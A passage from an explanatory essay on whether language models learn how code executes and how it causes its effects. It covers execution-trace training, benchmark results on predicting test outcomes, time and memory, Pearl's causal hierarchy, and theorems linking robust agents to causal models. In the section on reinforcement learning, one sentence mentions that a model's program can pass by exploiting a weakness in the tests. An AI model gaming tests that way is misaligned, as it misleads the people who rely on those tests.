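Thirty of the cases use a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best setting answered 6 of the 120 questions about this routine correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that even a strong model can be far from replacing actually running the code.

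### Why writing out a trace helps

Suppose a server refuses the first two requests from `fetch` and accepts the third, with status 200. This is the trace line by line:

| Line that runs | Attempt number, `i` | Latest status | Total waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for i in range(3)` | 0 | none yet | 0 seconds |
| `response = get(url)` | 0 | 429 | 0 seconds |
| `if response.status != 429` | 0 | 429 | 0 seconds |
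| `wait(2**i)` | 0 | 429 | 1 second |
| `for i in range(3)` | 1 | 429 | 1 second |
| `response = get(url)` | 1 | 429 | 1 second |
| `if response.status != 429` | 1 | 429 | 1 second |
| `wait(2**i)` | 1 | 429 | 3 seconds |
| `for i in range(3)` | 2 | 429 | 3 seconds |
| `response = get(url)` | 2 | 200 | 3 seconds |
| `if response.status != 429` | 2 | 200 | 3 seconds |
| `return response` | 2 | 200 | 3 seconds |

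A model that has to give the total wait immediately must combine all of this in a single pass. Writing the table splits the job into separate steps, as writing down each state did for the networks that tracked a light switch. Each row depends only on one line of code, the previous row and sometimes the server's reply.

The drawback of traces is their length. The trace for the contest program with 1,002 steps is about 6,000 lines long. Even if a model got each line right 99.99% of the time, it would have only about a 55% chance of getting the whole trace right.

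### A model trained on traces

Most language models are trained on far more source code than records of what the code does. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a large number of such records. It scored 94.3% on CRUXEval.

Each training example gives the source code and marks where execution starts. It then alternates between the values of the local variables and the line about to run, with dots replacing unchanged values. The format leaves out global variables and effects outside the program. A trace of `fetch` would show `i` and `response` but not the time spent waiting.

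The traces came from three main sources. The largest was a set of more than 120 million Python functions, for which the team generated inputs automatically. The team also traced the unit tests in more than 21,000 executable repository images, which are copies of software projects packaged with everything needed to run them. For the third source, another language model wrote 262,000 solutions to contest problems, some right and some wrong. The team kept 33,000 of these after dropping very long traces. A language model rewrote some of the traces as step-by-step descriptions in English. The team also trained Code World Model on 3 million records of software agents at work, including their commands and the resulting output.

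The team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, to measure what each kind of data contributed. The last column shows the share of problems each model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of 12 Python projects.

| Data added in the last part of training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
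| Developers' code changes | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces to the training data raised the output prediction score on CRUXEval by 29 points but left the repair of real software almost unchanged. The CRUXEval gain is less surprising given that most of the traces also came from Python functions with generated inputs, so the model had trained on very similar material. The flat repair score has at least two possible explanations. Poor knowledge of execution may not have been what limited repair, or the model may have had that knowledge and not used it.

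The team also asked the full-size model for CRUXEval outputs in four ways, before and after a final stage of training that rewarded correct solutions to programming and mathematics problems:

| How the model answers | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|
| At once, ordinary prompt | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| At once, trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

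A full trace was the best method until the model learned to reason in words in the final training stage. Reasoning in words then became the better method, but it uses more tokens, averaging 1,164 against 497 for a full trace.

Execution traces don't seem necessary for every judgement about what a program will do. Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, both scored about 94% when they reasoned about whether small programs would ever stop. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%.

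### Where the traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) had the model write full traces for CRUXEval and examined its mistakes. The model got 85.0% of the outputs right and 14.2% wrong, and ran out of space on 0.8%. Strings made up 73% of the wrong answers but only 46% of all outputs. The causes included methods such as `rstrip`, which GPT-4 had also got wrong.

To test whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. The model was right every time at a depth of five with numbers, lists and other non-string data, though there were only ten examples of each type. With strings, it was right 75% of the time at a depth of two and 25% at a depth of five. Independent errors adding up can't explain this drop, because the model got these string functions right 95.3% of the time on their own, which would give about 79% over five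 steps.

Rahmani blames the errors on how text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but that token doesn't appear among the tokens for "a-.-.b", so a model asked to split "a-.-.b" at each "-." can't simply look for a matching token. This explanation fits the errors, but Rahmani didn't test it by retraining the model with different tokens. The strings may also have become longer and stranger as the functions transformed them, making each step harder than it was in isolation.

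Code World Model also fails on long traces because it mispredicts which line runs next, even though it updates the variables very accurately. Rahmani tested it on programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, the task that is so hard for fixed-depth networks to do in one pass. Its accuracy collapsed after 64 steps, usually because it wrote the wrong next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model only had to update the values, it was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, which is about 99.9% accuracy per step.

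Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, tried to make traces shorter. Programmers usually examine a run with a debugger, which lets them pause at a chosen line or skip over a function call and look at the variables there, rather than going through every line. Beck and colleagues trained models to predict the program's state after such commands. They trained Code World Model further on 50 billion tokens of debugger sessions, and trained a much smaller model from scratch.

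The retrained Code World Model correctly predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval's outputs in one jump when the command named the line that returns the result. When the command didn't name that line, it scored 77.9%, still far above the original model's 58.1% in a single step. Accuracy fell as jumps skipped more of the program's run, and it fell faster for the small model.

In these tests, the models predicted the next line reliably, and most of their mistakes were in the values of variables. Rahmani's result looks like the opposite because the two measure different things. Beck and colleagues scored individual predictions, whereas in a trace of 128 steps, one wrong line makes every later line wrong.

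The same models can also work backwards from a given state and suggest inputs that would lead to it. Several answers may be right. If `fetch` returns a response with status 200, the server may have refused zero, one or two requests. Beck and colleagues therefore checked each proposed CRUXEval input by running the function on it, and 66.5% gave the required output.

### Predicting how real software runs

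Real software is larger than these functions, and developers care about more than its output. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), of the software company JetBrains, covered both using 435 examples from SWE-bench Verified. They ran tests on the software before and after its developers fixed a problem, and recorded whether each test passed, how long it took, how much memory it needed, and which functions and lines used the most time and memory.

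They then gave twelve models the test file and up to 500,000 characters of the relevant source code, and asked them to predict all of this without running anything. The prompt included every function that ran, so the models didn't have to search the project.

For the test outcomes, *precision* is the share of predicted failures that really were failures, and *recall* is the share of real failures that the model predicted. F1 combines the two:

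$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The next two columns of the table show the factor by which estimates were typically off, converted from the reported logarithmic errors. A 4 means that estimates were typically four times too high or too low. The last column shows how often the model's first five guesses included the slowest function.

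| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Memory off by | Time off by | Slowest function in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.987 | 0.735 | 0.842 | 5.4× | 4.9× | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.773 | 0.495 | 0.604 | 6.2× | 8.8× | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.907 | 0.390 | 0.545 | 5.7× | 22× | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.669 | 0.395 | 0.497 | 15× | 12× | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.821 | 0.345 | 0.486 | 6.8× | 15× | 15.9% |
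| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.762 | 0.320 | 0.451 | 6.7× | 12× | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.720 | 0.270 | 0.393 | 4.3× | 7.8× | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.959 | 0.235 | 0.378 | 3.7× | 3.8× | 15.4% |
| Code World Model | 0.636 | 0.210 | 0.316 | 10× | 65× | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.185 | 0.282 | 8.1× | 42× | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 7.4× | 10× | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.833 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 5.3× | 20× | 12.2% |

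GPT-5.5 predicted test outcomes far better than the other models, none of which reached an F1 of 0.61. The most common mistake was predicting that a failing test would pass. Bogomolov and Zharov suspect that models infer what code does from its names and comments. The failures are also hard to predict because they come from bugs the developers missed, so a model has to find the bug to know that the test will fail.

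The published precision and recall figures imply that 200 of the 435 tests failed. A baseline that always predicts failure would therefore have a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.63, higher than every model except GPT-5.5, but it would be right only 46% of the time. The same figures imply that GPT-5.5 was right about 87% of the time and gpt-oss-120b about 70%. Qwen3-30B predicted only six failures and was right 55% of the time, barely better than always predicting a pass.

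Models tended to overestimate small amounts of time and memory and underestimate large ones. On the best-fit line for GPT-5.4's time estimates, an actual time of 10 milliseconds corresponds to an estimate of about 20 milliseconds, and 10 seconds to about 5 seconds. Some smaller models repeatedly gave suspicious numbers. Qwen3-30B, for example, often answered "12345 ms". Bogomolov and Zharov also report anecdotally that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised their experiments, always predicted that a run would take about 20 minutes, whether it took 7 minutes or 2 hours.

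The models did worst at finding the code that used the most time or memory. For both functions and lines, and for both time and memory, every model included the heaviest item in its top five less than 20% of the time. The best result for lines was 10.6%, and most models were below 3%. Usually, most of the functions and lines they listed hadn't run at all. Some of these misses may come from how the question was asked. A line counted only if the model gave its exact number, but the prompt template doesn't show the source code with numbered lines, and counting lines in an excerpt gives wrong numbers wherever the excerpt leaves something out. The models also had trouble ranking the items that did run.

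### Did training on traces help?

Code World Model might have been expected to do well, since it had trained on so many executions. Bogomolov and Zharov compare it with Qwen3-30B, a general model of similar size:

| Task | Code World Model | Qwen3-30B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test outcome, F1 | 0.316 | 0.049 | Code World Model |
| Peak memory, typical error | 10× | 5.3× | Qwen3-30B |
| Time, typical error | 65× | 20× | Qwen3-30B |
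| Slowest function in top five | 6.7% | 12.2% | Qwen3-30B |
| Function using most memory in top five | 4.8% | 9.7% | Qwen3-30B |
| Slowest line in top five | 0.0% | 0.5% | too close to tell |
| Line using most memory in top five | 0.5% | 0.9% | too close to tell |

Code World Model did better at predicting the outcomes of tests, the one task its traces prepared it for, since those outcomes depend on the values of variables, which the traces record. The traces contained no times or amounts of memory. The model's time score is also partly an artefact, because in 247 cases it answered zero, with the explanation that the time couldn't be calculated precisely, and the scoring turned each zero into a hundredth of a millisecond.

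The comparison between Code World Model and Qwen3-30B is weaker evidence about traces than the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter models, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to traces. Meta's team had also kept the projects in SWE-bench out of Code World Model's agent records, and Qwen3-30B's developers may not have done the same. Still, both results suggest that a model can learn to trace small functions without learning much about how large software behaves. Rahmani cites other mixed findings, including one study in which adding traces of human-written functions made models worse.

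### Are the tests fair?

Programmers run a test to find out how long it takes rather than predicting it, and they use a profiler to find the slow parts because guesses are unreliable. A coding agent can do the same, so a model with low scores here can still be good at software work. But the low scores do count against the claim that the model has learned how software runs, because an agent can get the answer by running the code without that knowledge.

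Time also depends on the machine, which the prompt didn't describe, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 overestimated short tests and underestimated long ones. A computer three times faster divides every time by roughly three, so not knowing the machine's speed should throw off all of a model's estimates by about the same factor. Which function is slowest should depend even less on the machine.

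The lack of a human baseline is a more serious problem. Bogomolov and Zharov don't report how well programmers do with the same prompt, and almost anyone might fail to name the line that uses the most resources after reading hundreds of thousands of characters. Without that comparison, 16.8% shows that the task is hard for models, but not that they understand execution worse than people do.

The question format may also have lowered scores. Models had to answer ten items in one reply, with an explanation of two to four sentences, and they don't report how much the models could reason beforehand. This could matter a lot, given how much difference reasoning made in Chen and colleagues' test. The results also describe the models of early 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol.

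Another concern is that the scores may be too high, because the software and its bug fixes are public and a model may remember that a certain version of a project had a certain bug. GPT-5.5 found 73.5% of the failures and GPT-5.4 found only 23.5%, but GPT-5.5's estimates of time and memory were slightly worse. A better general understanding of execution would probably have improved all three. Either better bug-finding or better recall of known bugs could explain this pattern.

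A model that understands a fix should predict that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and running the test on both versions can check those predictions. Bogomolov and Zharov score each prediction separately, so a model that always predicts a pass gets credit for every repaired version. Scoring the two predictions together, on fixes written after the model was trained, would test whether it can predict what difference the fix makes.

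## What can be learned about causes without acting

Predicting what a bug fix will change means predicting the effect of an intervention, because a developer sets part of the program from outside. Finished programs show which features of code tend to occur together, but not necessarily what would happen if someone changed one of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that this limits every system that learns only by fitting observed data. If he is right, a language model trained only to predict existing code can't acquire a causal model of it.

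### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Here they are for `fetch`:

| Level | Symbols | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | Among programs whose caller waits 10 seconds, how many make three attempts? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If someone cut the caller's limit to 5 seconds, how many attempts would the program make? |
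| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | The server refused all three attempts. Would a fourth have succeeded? |

The bar means "given that", and *do*(*x*) is an intervention that sets *X* to *x*. In the last row, $y_x$ is the value *Y* would have had if *X* had been *x*, and *x′* and *y′* are the values *X* and *Y* actually had.

Randomised trials can answer questions about interventions, but answering a counterfactual question requires a model of the mechanism, as *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) divides the calculation into three steps. For the question about a fourth attempt, the steps are to estimate from the three refusals how long the server stays overloaded, change the 3 to a 4, and work out the result for a server in the same condition.

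Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose a program can send each request to one of two servers, East or West. In a trial that picks between them at random, each succeeds half the time. The servers might share a database, so that they always work or fail together, or West might be a backup that runs only when East is down. The trial gives the same result in both cases. But if a request to East failed, sending it to West instead would also have failed in the first case and would have succeeded in the second.

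The causal hierarchy theorem makes this point general. Write $L_i(M)$ for all the answers that a causal model *M* gives at level *i*. A higher level *j* *collapses* to level *i* for the true model *M\** if

$$L_i(M) = L_i(M^*) \;\Rightarrow\; L_j(M) = L_j(M^*)$$

for every possible model *M*. In other words, anyone who has all the answers at the lower level can work out the answers at the higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this almost never happens. In the version given by *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the models for which a level collapses have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has no chance of being one of them.

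Without assumptions, associations never determine the effects of interventions, according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). The effects of interventions do sometimes determine counterfactuals, including in fully deterministic systems, as many programs are. If a program uses no randomness and nothing outside it changes, one can find out what would have happened with a 4 in place of the 3 by running it again with a 4. This doesn't work for `fetch`, because the state of the server is unknown.

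The theorem allows for assumptions, which researchers routinely use to infer causes from observations. A learner that prefers simple rules, or has relevant knowledge from elsewhere, may well pick the right causal model, but the observations alone can't guarantee this.

### Two rules that fit the same programs

Let *T* be the caller's limit in seconds and *n* the number of attempts. Under rule A, developers set *n* to 3 out of habit. Under rule B, they choose the largest *n* that keeps the total wait below the limit:

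$$n = \max\{k : 2^k - 1 < T\}.$$

| Caller's limit, *T* | Attempts under rule A | Attempts under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 4 |

If *T* is 10 in every program a model trains on, both rules fit the data perfectly, and more programs of the same kind won't show which is right. Next-token prediction rewards the model for giving 3 a high probability under either rule. Their predictions differ only if someone changes the limit. With a limit of 5 seconds, the function waits 7 seconds over three refused attempts, so the caller stops waiting before it finishes.

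More varied programs seem to solve the problem. If the training data also include limits of 5 and 20 seconds, with two and four attempts, rule A no longer fits. But a third explanation does. Suppose a company gives its developers three templates, each of which sets both numbers:

| Template | *T* | *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 2 |
| Standard | 10 | 3 |
| Patient | 20 | 4 |

Every program now fits rule B, although developers who use a template copy its numbers without calculating anything. Whoever wrote the templates may have calculated them. If someone changes the limit in a standard program from 10 to 5, the number of attempts stays at 3.

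Suppose the three templates are equally common, and write *z* for the template. Among programs with a 5-second limit, all make two attempts, so $P(n = 2 \mid T = 5) = 1$. For an intervention, one has to remove the template's influence on *T* but keep its influence on *n*:

$$P(n = 2 \mid do(T = 5)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(n = 2 \mid z) = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Only the programs that already used the quick template have two attempts. The answer would be 1 under rule B. The same observations therefore support two very different predictions about the effect of changing the limit.

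The template is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together. Confounders mislead image classifiers too. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network trained to detect malignant skin lesions in photographs. Photographs that included a ruler were more likely to show malignant lesions, so the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. It did well on similar photographs, but placing a ruler beside a lesion doesn't change whether the lesion is malignant.

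### Text that reports interventions

Pearl's argument is about systems trained on observations, so whether it applies to language models depends on what their training text contains. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that passively received data can come from experiments. Someone who only reads the paper on a randomised trial still learns the results of an experiment. Text on the internet includes many reports of experiments, from scientific articles to descriptions of how a programmer tracked down a bug.

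The history of a software project may contain a record like this one:

| Change | *T* | *n* | Test with a server that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 3 | pass |
| Someone shortens the limit | 5 | 3 | fail |
| Someone reduces the attempts | 5 | 2 | pass |

This short record shows what happened after the limit changed, which thousands of finished programs do not show. *n* stayed at 3, so nothing in the software adjusts it automatically. The test then failed, and a developer lowered *n* in response. A learner with enough such records could work out that the limit affects the number of attempts, but only when a person notices the problem and changes *n*. Unit tests and program traces also record interventions, since somebody chose each input and ran the program on it.

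These records are far from ideal experiments. Developers often change several things at once, and they are more likely to write up a fix that worked than the attempts that failed. They also choose what to change for reasons that may affect the outcome, which reintroduces confounding. Even so, a model's training can be passive without all its data being at the level of association.

### Reciting causal facts

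In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal facts but conclude that language models "cannot be causal". Their argument uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from its causes and some hidden factors. They define a *meta* model whose variables encode causal facts about other models. For example, one variable might record whether a shorter limit calls for fewer retries. People write such facts down, so questions about retries and limits occur near their answers, and a language model can learn the correlation between the questions and the answers. They conjecture that this explains every correct answer a language model gives to a causal question. In their experiments, the models of the time were poor even at reciting causal facts.

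The conjecture is plausible for familiar questions. If thousands of pages contain the claim that aspirin relieves headaches, a model's correct answer about aspirin is no evidence that it can work out the effect of anything. But the conjecture is much less convincing when nobody has written the answer down. For example, with a limit of 37 seconds, `fetch` should make five attempts, because five take 31 seconds of waiting and six take 63. A model that reliably answers such questions for arbitrary limits has at least combined a causal fact with a calculation.

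The execution tests described earlier supply many such questions, because choosing a program's input is a simple intervention. GPT-5.6 Sol probably did not recite most of its correct predictions about contest programs from memory. But it was given the whole mechanism, because the source code determines the output. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested on unlabelled force values had to recognise the mechanism themselves, and they mostly failed. In the same essay, Mitchell reports knowing of little evidence that language models contain detailed causal simulators.

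### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could go beyond the causal facts in its data, as a person might learn to run new experiments by reading about other people's. They argue that a learner could in principle act well in a system it has never encountered, once its experiments there have given it the information it needs. To do this, it first copies a way of experimenting that is guaranteed to reveal the causal structure, such as changing each variable in turn. It then copies a way of using the results to reach a goal.

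In the main experiment, each system had five variables, A to E, with different causal links between them. A programmed expert changed each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to predict the expert's actions. The network never acted or received a reward during training.

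No training system had a causal path from D to E. The two variables could still be correlated, because other variables might influence both. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The network experimented, found the link and used it to get nearly the best possible reward.

A simpler strategy might also have earned a good reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of four simpler strategies. One repeats whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value. Another picks the change that had the largest effect, reversing it if the effect was negative. The other two use only correlations, one controlling for the remaining variables and the other not. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of any simpler strategy.

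A harder version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five. The trained network did the same when the cue marked combinations not seen in training, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions.

The study also used a game in which one feature of an object (its colour, shape or texture) determines whether picking it up earns a reward, but the player isn't told which. The player can transform objects with a magic wand to find out which feature matters, and then has to choose among new objects without the wand. In this game the network also learned to predict written explanations, such as that shape was the relevant feature, and it learned less well without them.

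Explanations could make up for confounded data. In one set of training games, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from its features which one mattered. Networks that learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations determined how the networks generalised, though they did not prove which feature was the cause. Explanations in code comments could help a language model in the same way, though wrong ones could mislead it.

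Lampinen and colleagues turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict the next token. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. When the third feature mattered in a new game, Chinchilla could run the right experiments and use their results, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

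The Chinchilla result is weaker than the results for the smaller networks. The researchers selected the example games that worked best on the two familiar features, and the model could have solved the third case by analogy if it had learned from ordinary text that colour, shape and texture are similar kinds of property. The result still shows that next-token prediction can produce a model that applies a method of experimenting to a case not in its examples.

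None of these results contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data recorded an expert's interventions and the learner could make its own when tested. In a follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the learner had to intervene during testing, not just observe. The systems were also tiny, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. This suggests distinguishing between the causes a language model can identify from a prompt alone and those it could discover if it were allowed to run code.

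### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a system must have learned if it makes good decisions after its environment changes.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent making a decision whose value depends on a set of environment variables. Someone intervenes on those variables, for example by fixing one at a certain value or adding a constant to it. An intervention can also be a mixture, in which chance decides between two others. The agent is told which intervention was made but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent's decisions are optimal after every such mixture, one can use those decisions to reconstruct the full causal graph, with its probabilities, for all the variables that affect the decision's value.

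This holds when the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its value, the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and the environment is not one of a few very finely tuned exceptions. If the agent falls short of the best possible value by a small amount *δ*, one can still recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to *δ*. Weak causal links may then be impossible to detect.

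The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to retry a request. Retrying is worth 1 if the server is free and −1 if it is overloaded, giving up is worth 0, and retries don't add to the load. We want to know *p*, the probability of overload when someone forces traffic to be high. Tell the agent that with probability *q* someone has only forced traffic to be high, and that otherwise they have overloaded the server as well. The expected value of retrying is

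$$q(1 - 2p) - (1 - q).$$

This is zero when $q = 1/(2 - 2p)$. An optimal agent retries above that value of *q* and gives up below it. If it switches at 0.625, *p* must be 0.2. Repeating the procedure with traffic forced to be low gives a second probability. If the two differ, traffic affects overload and isn't merely correlated with it. We can therefore infer this causal fact from the agent's decisions, even if no one can find it written in the agent.

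The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner can get this far. Richens and Everitt use it to show that if the training data fit several causal models, a learner can't be sure of adapting to every change. A model trained only on programs with a 10-second limit is in this position, because rules A and B require different responses to a new limit.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues varied the agent's goal instead of its environment. The agent observes the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its rules stay the same over time. A goal is a series of up to *n* steps to complete in order, or a choice between such series. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

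From the actions that such an agent chooses, Richens and colleagues can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}.$$

Longer goals require the agent's behaviour to reflect the environment more precisely. For example, if the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 100 steps, its behaviour determines a transition probability of 0.7 to within about 0.09.

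Their proof also uses a switch between two options. Suppose a server accepts each request with probability 0.7, and an agent must send ten requests and choose between two goals, at most *r* acceptances or more than *r*. Its first action commits it to one of them. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An observer who knows only that the agent switches goals between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7 can infer that the probability of acceptance lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More requests would narrow the range.

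Agents that only have to achieve an immediate result are an exception. To pick the action most likely to work on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that one can't recover any of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

In tests, the method recovered models that were fairly accurate on average even from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. These agents learned from random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and each failed completely at some goals. The models improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The result therefore holds more widely than the strict conditions suggest, at least in a small environment.

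The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may omit causal links between variables that change at the same time. For example, an agent could predict that choosing the quick template will produce a limit of 5 and two attempts, but its behaviour might not show whether the limit determines the number of attempts. Adapting to changes in the environment, as in the 2024 theorem, therefore requires more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged environment.

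### Do the theorems apply to language models?

The theorems don't show that any existing language model has a causal model. They apply to agents that cope with a very large set of changes or goals, and a network that fails to navigate Manhattan after one detour doesn't qualify. A language model that repairs software also doesn't meet the 2025 theorem's condition that the agent observes everything, since it has access to only part of the project and almost no information about the people who use it.

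The exception for short-sighted agents doesn't cover next-token prediction, even though a language model predicts one token at a time. The exception concerns an agent that only chooses actions, while a language model in training has to assign accurate probabilities to other people's choices. Neither 2025 result is about that task. The results become relevant when someone uses the model to pursue goals, and then they depend on how well it pursues them, not on how it was trained.

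Even if an agent met every condition, the theorems would show only that its behaviour contains the same information as a causal model. They don't show that the agent plans with such a model, or that a probe could find one in its hidden states. Their main use here is to show that a system can't adapt to every relevant change by surface patterns alone, since whatever mechanism it uses must contain that information. Partial success implies less, but Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer kinds of change to have learned part of the causal structure.

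Richens and Everitt see something "much like a causal model" in Othello-GPT, because its predictions changed to match edits to its internal encoding of the board. But those edits put the new board directly into the network's hidden state. A fuller causal model would also have to let the network infer the new board from a description of someone reaching over and flipping a disc.

### A model's own actions

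Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also objected in 2025 that language models learn what people say rather than what their own actions cause. The training text may describe many experiments, but other people ran them, and the model never gets feedback on whether its own actions had the results it predicted.

A language model that learns from other people's actions can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence of the same causes. Suppose developers follow rule B, limits of 5, 10 and 20 seconds are equally common, and the developers know the limit but don't write it down. In their code, three attempts are a reliable sign of a 10-second limit. Now suppose a model writes `range(3)` without any information about the limit. Its choice of 3 is not evidence about the caller, but if it treats that 3 as it would treat a developer's, it may then write a comment saying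 that the caller waits 10 seconds. The comment would be right only a third of the time. In Pearl's notation, the model would be using $P(T = 10 \mid n = 3)$, which is 1, in place of $P(T = 10 \mid do(n = 3))$, which is 1/3.

Lampinen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ortega and others on how confounding affects passively trained models. The remedy that Ortega and others propose needs an expert who can respond to the learner, so recordings of an expert aren't enough. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more reliable causal strategies.

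Sutton's objection is strongest against a model that never receives feedback. It is weaker when the text shows the result of an action, such as a failed test, and when the model can test its ideas while working. The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained had never acted before they were evaluated, but they learned from the results as soon as they could act.

### Training by running code

Developers now also train language models on the results of their own programs. The model receives a task and writes several solutions, a computer runs each one against tests, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful programs more likely. In a common form of this reinforcement learning, the adjustment for each program is proportional to

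$$(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log P(\text{program} \mid \text{task}),$$

where *r* is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, $\bar r$ is the average for all the solutions to that task, and the last part is the direction in which to change the weights to make that program more probable.

Suppose the task is to write `fetch` for a caller with a 5-second limit. One test uses a server that always refuses, and the function must return within the limit. In the other, the server refuses once and then accepts. The model writes four solutions:

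| Attempts in the solution | Always refuses | Refuses once | *r* | *r* − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fail | pass | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | fail | pass | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | pass | pass | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 | pass | fail | 0 | −0.25 |

The four solutions run with the same caller and servers, so no template or other hidden cause can explain why only one of them passed. The model has in effect run a small experiment on *n*. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) similarly places ordinary learning from examples at the level of association and multi-armed bandits, where a learner tries options and observes the reward from each, at the level of intervention.

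This training also has gaps. The model can change the code but not the caller, so rules A and B will earn the same rewards if every training task has a 10-second limit. To distinguish them, the tasks must also vary *T*. A program can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests, and the reward doesn't identify which line determined the result.

Reinforcement learning on executed code partly answers Sutton's objection, since the model now learns from what its own programs do. But it also makes success harder to interpret, because a recent model's ability to predict the effect of a bug fix may come from next-token prediction, the later training or both. The later training that Millière and Buckner cite against the redescription fallacy is therefore also a reason not to attribute everything these models do to next-token prediction.

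When Meta's Code World Model wrote out full traces, it did almost as well on CRUXEval before its final stage of reinforcement learning as after it, although its reasoning in words improved much more. It therefore seems to have learned much of what it knows about execution by predicting records of programs that others had run. But those records contained unusually many interventions and covered small functions whose complete rules appear in the code. There is no comparable record of what developers would have written if their callers' limits had been different.

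## Why a piece of code was written

To learn why developers wrote a piece of code, a reader usually has to infer their reasons from what they left behind. Those reasons are different from what the code does and from what its author meant it to do, though the three are easy to confuse. Whoever wrote `fetch` presumably meant it to get the page if the server recovers soon enough, and to give up otherwise. `fetch` also waits uselessly after the last refusal, which was not part of that intention. Why the author chose three attempts is a separate question.

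Running a program shows what it does. Tests and specifications usually show what its developers meant it to do, at least in the cases they thought of. Their reasons for writing it may appear in a comment or a discussion, but many are never recorded.

### A programmer's theory

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. It also argues that documents can't carry this knowledge. Naur called the knowledge a theory, using the word as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

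A programmer who has the theory of a program has three abilities, which `fetch` can illustrate:

- The programmer can explain how the program relates to the world. In `fetch`, the number 429 corresponds to a server that is turning requests away.
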